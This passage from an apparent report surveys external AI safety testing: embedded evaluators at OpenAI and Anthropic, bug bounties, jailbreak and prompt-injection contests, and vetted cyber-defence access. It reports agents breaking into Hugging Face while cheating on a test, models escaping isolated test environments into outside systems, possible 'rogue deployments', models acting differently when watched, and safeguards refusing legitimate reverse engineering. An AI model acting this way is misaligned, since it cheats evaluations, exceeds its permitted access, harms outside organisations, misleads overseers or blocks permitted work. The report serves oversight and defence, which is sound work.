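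METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced models, illustrates how these arrangements have developed. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its staff called their first pre-release tests "informal". They had tested GPT-4, but wrote that they would need the final version and the chance to train it themselves to judge its dangerous abilities reliably. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships with developers, including on OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). METR also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

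The tests now cover AI companies as well as their individual models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each developer periodically, partly using information requested from the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an exercise in February and March 2026. They gave METR more private information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without authorisation, but could not make them very hard to stop.

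Anthropic has also asked METR to review Anthropic's risk assessments. For a review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. It later reviewed part of a report from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes evidence that includes five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can check whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence, but still depends on the company to supply the right documents.

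Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities and regional experts, is closer to OpenAI's network than to these reviews. Google and Meta took part in the METR exercise, but that does not show how they choose people to test an individual product. Networks and reviews serve different purposes, so a company may need both. For example, METR's staff can examine how a developer monitors its agents, but they may not know how to write a convincing phishing email in Portuguese.

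The prompt-injection laboratory could do some of this work, but it has only two people, and a developer would have to wait for them to finish teaching or writing a paper. A developer that needs continuity can instead sign one agreement with a specialist organisation that has security procedures and staff available at short notice. However, a specialist organisation can come to depend on good relations with the few companies it tests, which is a smaller risk for an academic who spends ten hours a year on the work.

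### When tests reached real organisations

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two sets of incidents in 2026 in which cybersecurity tests caused the kind of harm they should have helped to prevent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments that should have been isolated, then entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them.

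A developer needs to test attacks to know what a model can do before releasing it, but it must treat the test environment as a possible source of harm. In the invented campaign, before the agent starts work, the developer should check that the practice network has no route to the internet, and it should watch for unexpected connections throughout. A written instruction to attack only certain machines is not enough if the agent may ignore it.

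Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, also investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days at OpenAI's offices and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, or at most 18 person-days on site. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were overconfident. The investigation produced a detailed public account, but the investigators could not check all of the evidence themselves.

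Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, gives several reasons to start earlier. A model may do serious damage inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which an outsider cannot learn by prompting the model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

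### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators work inside the company. These are outside experts who can study how a developer trains, tests and uses its models, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same promise. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, in which developers agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

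Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise in advanced models and should not own shares in the company they assess.

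An evaluator can have other financial ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its assessment, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture could still do careful work, but it has more to lose from a critical report than a nonprofit that pays its own staff.

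OpenAI took longer to start. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that the company offered assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with staff. Each organisation has a different task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including problems that the company's own tests missed.
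- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

Goodfire's work is closest to ordinary consultancy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's findings may make models safer, but an assessment meant mainly for the developer's own staff will probably provide less independent scrutiny.

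The published terms differ in detail. The table includes the Hugging Face investigation for comparison.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Three people, six days on site | Records of the Hugging Face incident | Too much material to read without AI agents |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Employee-like access | A small team for a large company |
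| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can limit information and choose which staff take part |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, team size not announced | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only | No published results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months checking four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine controls. If they all work full-time, that is about 500 person-days, roughly 28 times the maximum on-site time for the Hugging Face investigation. The plan follows Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommended that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Checking specific claims gives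 the reader a clear result, but an important risk could fall outside all four.

### Whether the access meets the promise

Altman promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's first arrangements do not provide it. Transluce, one of the evaluators, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can refuse requests for more access. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than METR proposed.

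Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. She explained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees can point out what an outsider has missed. Apollo's team may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive discussion with anyone else. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

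Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would give OpenAI less control. This is a fair objection to calling the work an audit, but there are good reasons for some restrictions. An assessor who can read everything could leak a model's code or an unfixed security flaw, either by accident or because an attacker breaks into a laptop. OpenAI could reduce that risk by having assessors work on its devices in its offices, as Transluce will, without choosing which employees they may question.

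Under its agreement, Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The Hugging Face incident involved internal agents, so the public report could omit evidence about the kind of system that caused the most concern. An unredacted version will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it, but the committee's review is not a substitute for public scrutiny.

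The evaluators won the right to describe their restrictions. Transluce plans to list what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee had told Apollo. Mowshowitz quotes another useful condition that lets OpenAI remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Readers will therefore have some idea of what is missing, which was often impossible with the confidential work of individual red-teamers.

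A dispute over staff has made these promises harder to trust. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October and told CNBC they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less from staff interviews, even those the company permits.

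Anthropic has gone further in granting formal access, but its first METR team has only six people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the arrangement and hoped other developers would copy it. Both can be right, since six people can find serious problems in the areas they study without being able to vouch for the rest.

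The early schemes also fall short of what some researchers wanted. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They wanted evaluators to examine how internal agents are monitored, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots cover parts of this list for a limited time. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to begin in early December 2026. Transluce intends to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not agreed the details with OpenAI.

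## Bounties and contests that pay for results

Bounties and contests pay only for results, so a developer can invite thousands of people to search its products and pay very few of them. Searchers get nothing for work that doesn't produce a qualifying result, and they have little reason to look for flaws that the rules exclude.

### The expected income from a search

Suppose one of the prompt-injection laboratory's researchers spends 80 hours looking for a flaw in an email agent. The researcher has a 20% chance of finding one that meets the bounty's rules, and a 75% chance that nobody else reported it first. The chance of payment is 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%, so the expected income from a $5,000 bounty is $750.

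The hours and chances are invented, but three of the payments below come from OpenAI's bounties.

| Payment for a valid report | Expected income | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $591, a recent average in OpenAI's security bounty | $89 | $1.11 |
| $5,000 | $750 | $9.38 |
| $7,500, OpenAI's top payment for a safety flaw | $1,125 | $14.06 |
| $30,000, OpenAI's usual maximum for a critical security flaw | $4,500 | $56.25 |

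The last row is too optimistic, because critical flaws are rarer and the chance of finding one is probably well below 15%. The averages also don't show the risk of earning nothing, which even at 15% would be about one in five after ten searches, or 800 hours of work. A red-teaming contract at $50 an hour would pay $4,000 for the first 80 hours whatever the result. A $5,000 bounty would need an 80% chance of payment to match that on average.

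Bounties pay much better for a researcher who has already found a flaw during other work. If the report takes five hours to write and still has a 75% chance of being first, its expected value is $3,750, or $750 an hour. Bounties are therefore a good way for developers to buy findings that people already have, but they are poorly suited to funding long investigations that may lead nowhere.

Developers learn little from failed searches, since nobody reports them. Anthropic did measure the effort in one case. SecurityWeek reports that an external bounty on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, US officials heard soon after the model's release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department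 barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew it from the public. Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and its severity remained in dispute. If Anthropic was right, the finding does not contradict the bounty's result, which concerned only universal jailbreaks.

### From scope to disclosure

An ordinary security flaw is the easier case. For example, a researcher might suspect that one customer can open another customer's files on an AI developer's website. The May 2026 version of the rules for Anthropic's public security bounty illustrates most of the steps.

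The researcher first checks whether the product and the type of flaw are in scope. Anthropic excludes denial-of-service attacks, physical break-ins and the deception of its staff, among other things. It also treats flaws in a test version as less important for the first month after that version's release. The researcher may not attack anyone else's account, so the safe method is to create two accounts and try to open one account's files from the other. Anthropic offers safe harbour to people who follow the rules in good faith.

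Anthropic wants one flaw per report, with steps its staff can repeat and a working demonstration. Researchers should exploit the flaw only as far as necessary to prove it exists, and may not keep any data. Theoretical reports, including those written by AI, can be closed without payment.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report of a flaw within three business days. Its staff then try to reproduce the flaw and check whether they already know about it. Only the first reproducible report earns money, and several flaws with the same cause count as one. In May 2026 Anthropic warned that it was already working on a broad repair to the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool. It said it would probably treat new reports on those prompts as duplicates, so even good work on them might earn nothing.

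Staff next estimate severity, or how much damage an attacker could do. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI started from a public rating scale maintained by Bugcrowd, the company that hosts its bounty, but could change the rating based on likelihood or impact. OpenAI makes the final decision, but it promised a detailed explanation to researchers whose reports it downgraded.

OpenAI's top payment for a security flaw was $20,000 until the company raised it in March 2025. The current maximum is nearly $172,000, including bonuses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) puts the base payment at up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one.

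Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains the calculation behind the maximum. OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality. A third bonus rewards loyalty to the programme. The top figure is $171,925, so the multiplier for the most loyal researchers must also be 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

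A newcomer with an equally good report on the same flaw would receive at most $149,500. The loyalty bonus encourages skilled people to return, but it also gives them a reason to concentrate on one company's products.

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the $171,925 reward is an illustration, not a sum OpenAI has paid. In another of OpenAI's illustrations, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The increase for ordinary serious flaws may matter more to researchers than the new maximum, which very few will approach.

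The typical payment was far lower before the change. DIGIT, a technology news site, found in March 2026 that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws, with an average payment of $590.95 over the latest three months. Three years earlier, The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported an average of about $786 for the first 50 flaws. Even if a different person had found each of those flaws, only about 1% of those who had signed up would have earned anything by then.

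Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the flaws they find, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation first. Google goes further under *Expanding Transparency* by automatically publishing reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000 in its main bounty. It waits at least 30 days after the repair, lets the researcher remain anonymous and excludes reports from special events that may involve unreleased products. Other researchers can then learn from the best reports, including what evidence persuaded Google to pay.

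### The cost of checking reports

AI tools have made reports much easier to write, but the developer's staff still have to check them. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long.

When a smaller share of reports is useful, staff spend more time checking reports for each useful one. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, about one in six of the first 140 or so reports on its generative AI products led to a change by the product's team, a similar rate to its bounties as a whole. If each check takes 30 minutes, Google spends three hours checking reports for every useful one. If only one report in 60 were useful, it would spend 30 hours.

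Several organisations have ended or changed their bounties because they found them too burdensome. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended theirs in January 2026. GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). 24 Kanal's *Пользователи сами виноваты*, citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026 because most of the automated ones were invalid. Google promised an update in early 2027 and still pays for patches to open-source software.

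OpenAI's new bonus for good evidence may reduce the same problem, since an invented flaw cannot have a working demonstration. Clubic notes, however, that OpenAI does not present the bonus as a response to AI-written reports. Programmes can also admit only people with a track record, as private bounties do, but this excludes capable beginners along with the spam.

### Why failures of model behaviour are harder to judge

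Jailbreaks and prompt injections are harder to fit into a bounty than ordinary software bugs. If a bug lets one customer open another's files, everyone agrees that something is wrong, and a programmer can correct the code. OpenAI excluded problems with its models' behaviour from its first bounty in 2023 because, The Record reports, they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

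One difficulty for bounty programmes is deciding what counts as a flaw. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature. For example, an email agent has to read messages from strangers. Its developer could stop attacks sent in those messages by removing that ability, but the product would lose most of its value. The developer can instead make attacks less likely to succeed or limit the harm they cause.

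Reproduction is also uncertain, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. In its Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026, OpenAI accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. The announcement does not specify the number of attempts, though that number can decide the outcome. If staff try an attack 20 times and require ten successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass about 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail about 13% of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors but make triage more expensive.

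The 50% rule also leaves some dangerous attacks unpaid. An injection that works 10% of the time would succeed against about 100 users if 1,000 users' agents read it. OpenAI needs some threshold to exclude flukes, but requiring a lower success rate over more attempts would cover more of the attacks that criminals could use.

Severity is the third problem. In its draft framework for rating cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic observed that there was no agreed way to describe how serious one is. Its own proposal rates each jailbreak on four questions:

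- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker discover or obtain it?

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff may raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0 regardless of its other scores.

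The rating of the same behaviour can therefore change over time. Anthropic's example is a model that somebody has jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. A bounty that used the scale would have to assess each report against the tools available at the time, so a slow decision could cost the researcher money.

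Developers can avoid some of these arguments by defining a narrow test in advance. For the biological bounty on GPT-5.5, OpenAI set five questions and promised $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt made the model answer all of them. This makes success fairly easy to recognise. However, the test provides little evidence about topics outside the five questions, and any award for the second person to succeed was discretionary.

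### How the developers' bounties compare

The most open programmes for AI flaws generally exclude jailbreaks, while the programmes that pay for jailbreaks select their participants and require secrecy.

| Programme | Entry | What it pays for | Top payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Same basic rules as its security bounty |
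| OpenAI Bio Bounty | By application | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | By application | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Public | Harmful actions, data leaks and similar flaws in AI products | $30,000 | Coordinated disclosure |
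| Microsoft cloud bounties and Zero Day Quest | Public bounties, plus a live event | Security flaws in cloud and AI products | $100,000 | Coordinated disclosure |

OpenAI's safety bounty pays $7,500 for severe problems that the researcher can reproduce consistently, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a summary of press coverage. The researcher's report must also recommend a remedy. OpenAI's security and safety teams can pass reports to each other, so a flaw in an agent might earn $7,500 as a safety problem but $30,000 if staff classify it as a critical security flaw.

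OpenAI keeps biological jailbreaks in a separate private programme. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic has also raised its maximum reward for a universal jailbreak. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for attacks on safeguards it had not yet released. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a maximum of $25,000 for a programme that was invite-only so that staff could give timely feedback. The maximum is now $35,000.

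Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current filters, so they spend time on failed attempts but pay no model fees. Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are. Participants may say that they took part, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic's security bounty, by contrast, supports eventual publication. The company has good reason to protect biological information, but an academic who needs publications gets less from a secret result than a professional tester does.

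Google's AI bug bounty programme is open to anyone but does not pay for reports about the content a model produces. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* explains that the programme excludes problems such as hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. According to Boorghani's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google wants users to report harmful text through the product itself so that its safety teams can diagnose the behaviour and retrain the whole model. McDade's (2025) *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* gives a base payment of up to $20,000 for harmful actions in flagship products such as Gmail, with bonuses bringing the maximum to $30,000.

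The laboratory's attack on an email agent fits Google's bounty well, and it fits OpenAI's if it works at least half the time. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty covers only biological threats, and its security bounty excludes problems with a model's responses, though researchers can report those by email. A researcher who needs income will therefore test Google's or OpenAI's agent first, even if Anthropic's is easier to attack.

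Published totals are hard to compare. Google has given the most detail about AI payments. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that Google's AI-related payments totalled $890,000, including $350,000 from the new AI programme. One live event produced 70 valid reports and $400,000 in payments, an average of about $5,700 per report. At least part of the event's payments must fall outside the AI programme's $350,000.

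ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, but the figures do not separate AI from other products. Microsoft's Zero Day Quest event on cloud and AI security received nearly 700 reports and paid $2.3 million, or about $3,300 per report submitted. OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded two reports within days of opening, at an average of $500, according to DIGIT. Anthropic's programme page gives no totals.

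### What contests add

The organiser of a contest sets the task, closing date and prize fund in advance. The organiser can also record every attempt and so count the failures, a figure that bounties normally lack. Four contests held between 2023 and 2025 used this design in different ways.

| Contest | Competitors and task | Main prizes | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova AI Challenge | Ten university teams, five attacking AI coding assistants and five defending them | $250,000 for the best team on each side, $100,000 for each runner-up | Research papers, attack systems and methods for training safer coding models |
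| LLMail-Inject | 839 participants attacking a simulated email assistant | $10,000 in total | A public dataset of 208,095 unique attacks |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute contest | Nearly 2,000 participants attacking 22 AI agents | $171,800 in total | A benchmark built from the strongest attacks |
| DARPA AI Cyber Challenge | Seven finalist teams building systems that find and patch flaws | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million in the final | Open-source systems and patches for real software |

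**Amazon's contest** resembled a grant as much as a prize. Each university team received computing credits and $250,000 in sponsorship, so even a losing team could pay its students. Amazon spent $2.5 million on this sponsorship and $700,000 on the four prizes. The attackers built automated systems that conversed with the defenders' models and tried to obtain malicious or insecure code. Amazon rewarded attackers for variety as well as success, so they could not win by repeating one trick, and it penalised defenders whose models became less useful. In July 2025 it named the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign the best defender and Purdue University the best attacker.

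The design is closer to real conditions than a test with fixed attacks, because both sides could improve between rounds. But the defenders worked with a fairly small model that Amazon supplied, and their methods may not work as well on a much larger one.

**LLMail-Inject**, which Microsoft ran with academic partners from December 2024, is the closest match to the prompt-injection laboratory's work. Participants wrote emails meant to make an AI assistant take an action its user had not requested. The organisers protected the assistant with several published defences, separately and in combination, and participants could adjust their attacks after seeing the results. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) released the attacks and the contest's code with their paper, *LLMail-Inject*.

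The prize fund is about $12 per participant, so most people must have taken part out of interest or for practice. The dataset may be more useful to a laboratory than a prize. The laboratory could compare its three defences on thousands of attacks that people designed to beat other defences, although testing with those attacks may underestimate what a person could do against a new defence.

**Gray Swan's contest** tested agents in 44 realistic settings in spring 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of which caused an agent to break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports these counts and a later test of 19 models on the resulting benchmark. Nearly all the agents broke their rules on most tasks within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models were not much harder to attack.

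The success rate of about 3.3% per attempt depends on who took part and how the prizes influenced them, so it does not measure the risk to an ordinary user. Developers have since replaced the models tested in the contest, and the benchmark is useful mainly for checking whether the newer models do better.

**DARPA's contest** paid for software repairs rather than attacks on AI. The agency planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the finalists' systems had to find and patch the flaws without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that gave the teams model credits. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

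The systems also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. Finding these is better evidence of practical value than finding the planted flaws, which the organisers had to make detectable and easy to score. Four of the seven teams released their systems as open source when the contest ended, and the others were due to follow.

Team Atlanta, a group of university and industry researchers, won first prize. Trail of Bits came second, eight months before OpenAI announced its grant.

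## Vetted access and model credits for defenders

Grants and prizes are little help to a defender whose model refuses to do the work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore began to relax their safeguards for vetted users. They also gave away large amounts of model credits, which became each company's largest form of support for defenders by value.

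### How safeguards block legitimate work

A filter separate from the model can block, slow or reroute a request before the model finishes answering, or the model can decline because its developer trained it to. OpenAI treats filtering and refusal as different problems, and a user may have to get past both.

According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked Hugging Face's reverse engineering while it was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. The safeguards misclassified this work, which involves taking a program apart to learn what it does, as an attempted attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A company under attack can't wait days for account approval, so vetted access helps most if defenders apply before they need it.

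OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the results of an internal test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red are the company's lower and higher tiers of vetted access.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
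| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the outer filters but made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's trained refusals remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of them because OpenAI had trained it to refuse less. For example, it was the only one of the four to supply a tool that bypasses the Mac password store and decrypts Chrome cookies. The test measures willingness rather than skill. On another internal test, of how well models find and report flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because its reports were sometimes too short.

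### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity, and OpenAI warned that they might interrupt security professionals while it adjusted the monitors. OpenAI allowed riskier work for people who passed its identity and trust checks, and ran an invite-only programme for teams that needed more permissive models. In April it widened the pilot and gave vetted researchers a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

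Daybreak followed in May, combining vetted access with OpenAI's code-checking tools and a group of partner companies. At first, approved organisations mainly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test. A partner programme then allowed security vendors to build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June. This meant a small company could benefit from the model through a vendor without passing the checks itself.

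OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August. By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, and partners were announcing more than 35 products and services that included its models.

### What OpenAI asks for and what it allows

Independent researchers apply as individuals and can apply only for Blue. The rules OpenAI published in November require them to be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by text message. The account must also have a physical security key; a passkey saved on a phone does not count. Researchers can start the identity check only after meeting these requirements, and passing it does not guarantee approval.

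These requirements came in gradually. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for software flaws as a hobby, said he joined Blue just by uploading a photo of his driving licence. OpenAI began requiring security keys in September and gave existing users until 1 October to comply. The keys make it harder for a criminal to take over a verified researcher's account, but they can't be used to check the researcher's own intentions.

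A company's administrator submits one application. OpenAI may ask about the company's security skills, the defensive work it plans and the workspace it will use. When deciding, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably favours a large security vendor over a local bank, though OpenAI does not publish how much weight it gives each criterion. A commercial contract does not guarantee access. Government bodies have an easier route, since OpenAI promises Blue to every one it verifies. They can also request Red, but they pay the full commercial price.

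The Blue tier covers work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. The Red tier adds penetration testing and exploit development, and requires a separate approval with stronger checks. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to individuals. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some still had it as an exception.

Under either tier, users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, so a tester hired to attack a company's web shop may not follow a flaw into a supplier's server, even if the model would help. Users also may not resell their access or use it to serve customers, which requires the partner programme.

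The safeguards a person faces depend on the model and the person's employer as well as the tier. At the end of November, OpenAI gave an independent researcher with Blue fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but ordinary safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models. An equally skilled employee with Blue at a company that also had Red could get fewer refusals on Astra and two of the GPT-6.1 models.

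### Anthropic's move from invitations to applications

Anthropic started with a smaller group and a stronger model. Its Project Glasswing launched in April with 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. They and more than 40 other organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Open-source maintainers could apply for access separately.

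In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the model.

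People outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which in July was free and had a single level. It relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
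|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but demand was causing delays in December |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

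An individual applying for Defense Access shows a photo ID, describes the planned work and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it has certain security controls. Most operators of critical infrastructure belong in this tier because they need to repair their systems rather than attack them.

Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. Applicants must run background checks, use devices that the organisation controls and restrict what can leave their networks. They also need evidence of competence that others can check, and Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An established testing firm can meet this requirement with one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A company's own red team must prove that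 the company runs a serious security programme, for example by showing that it has run a paid bug bounty for at least a year. The team must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

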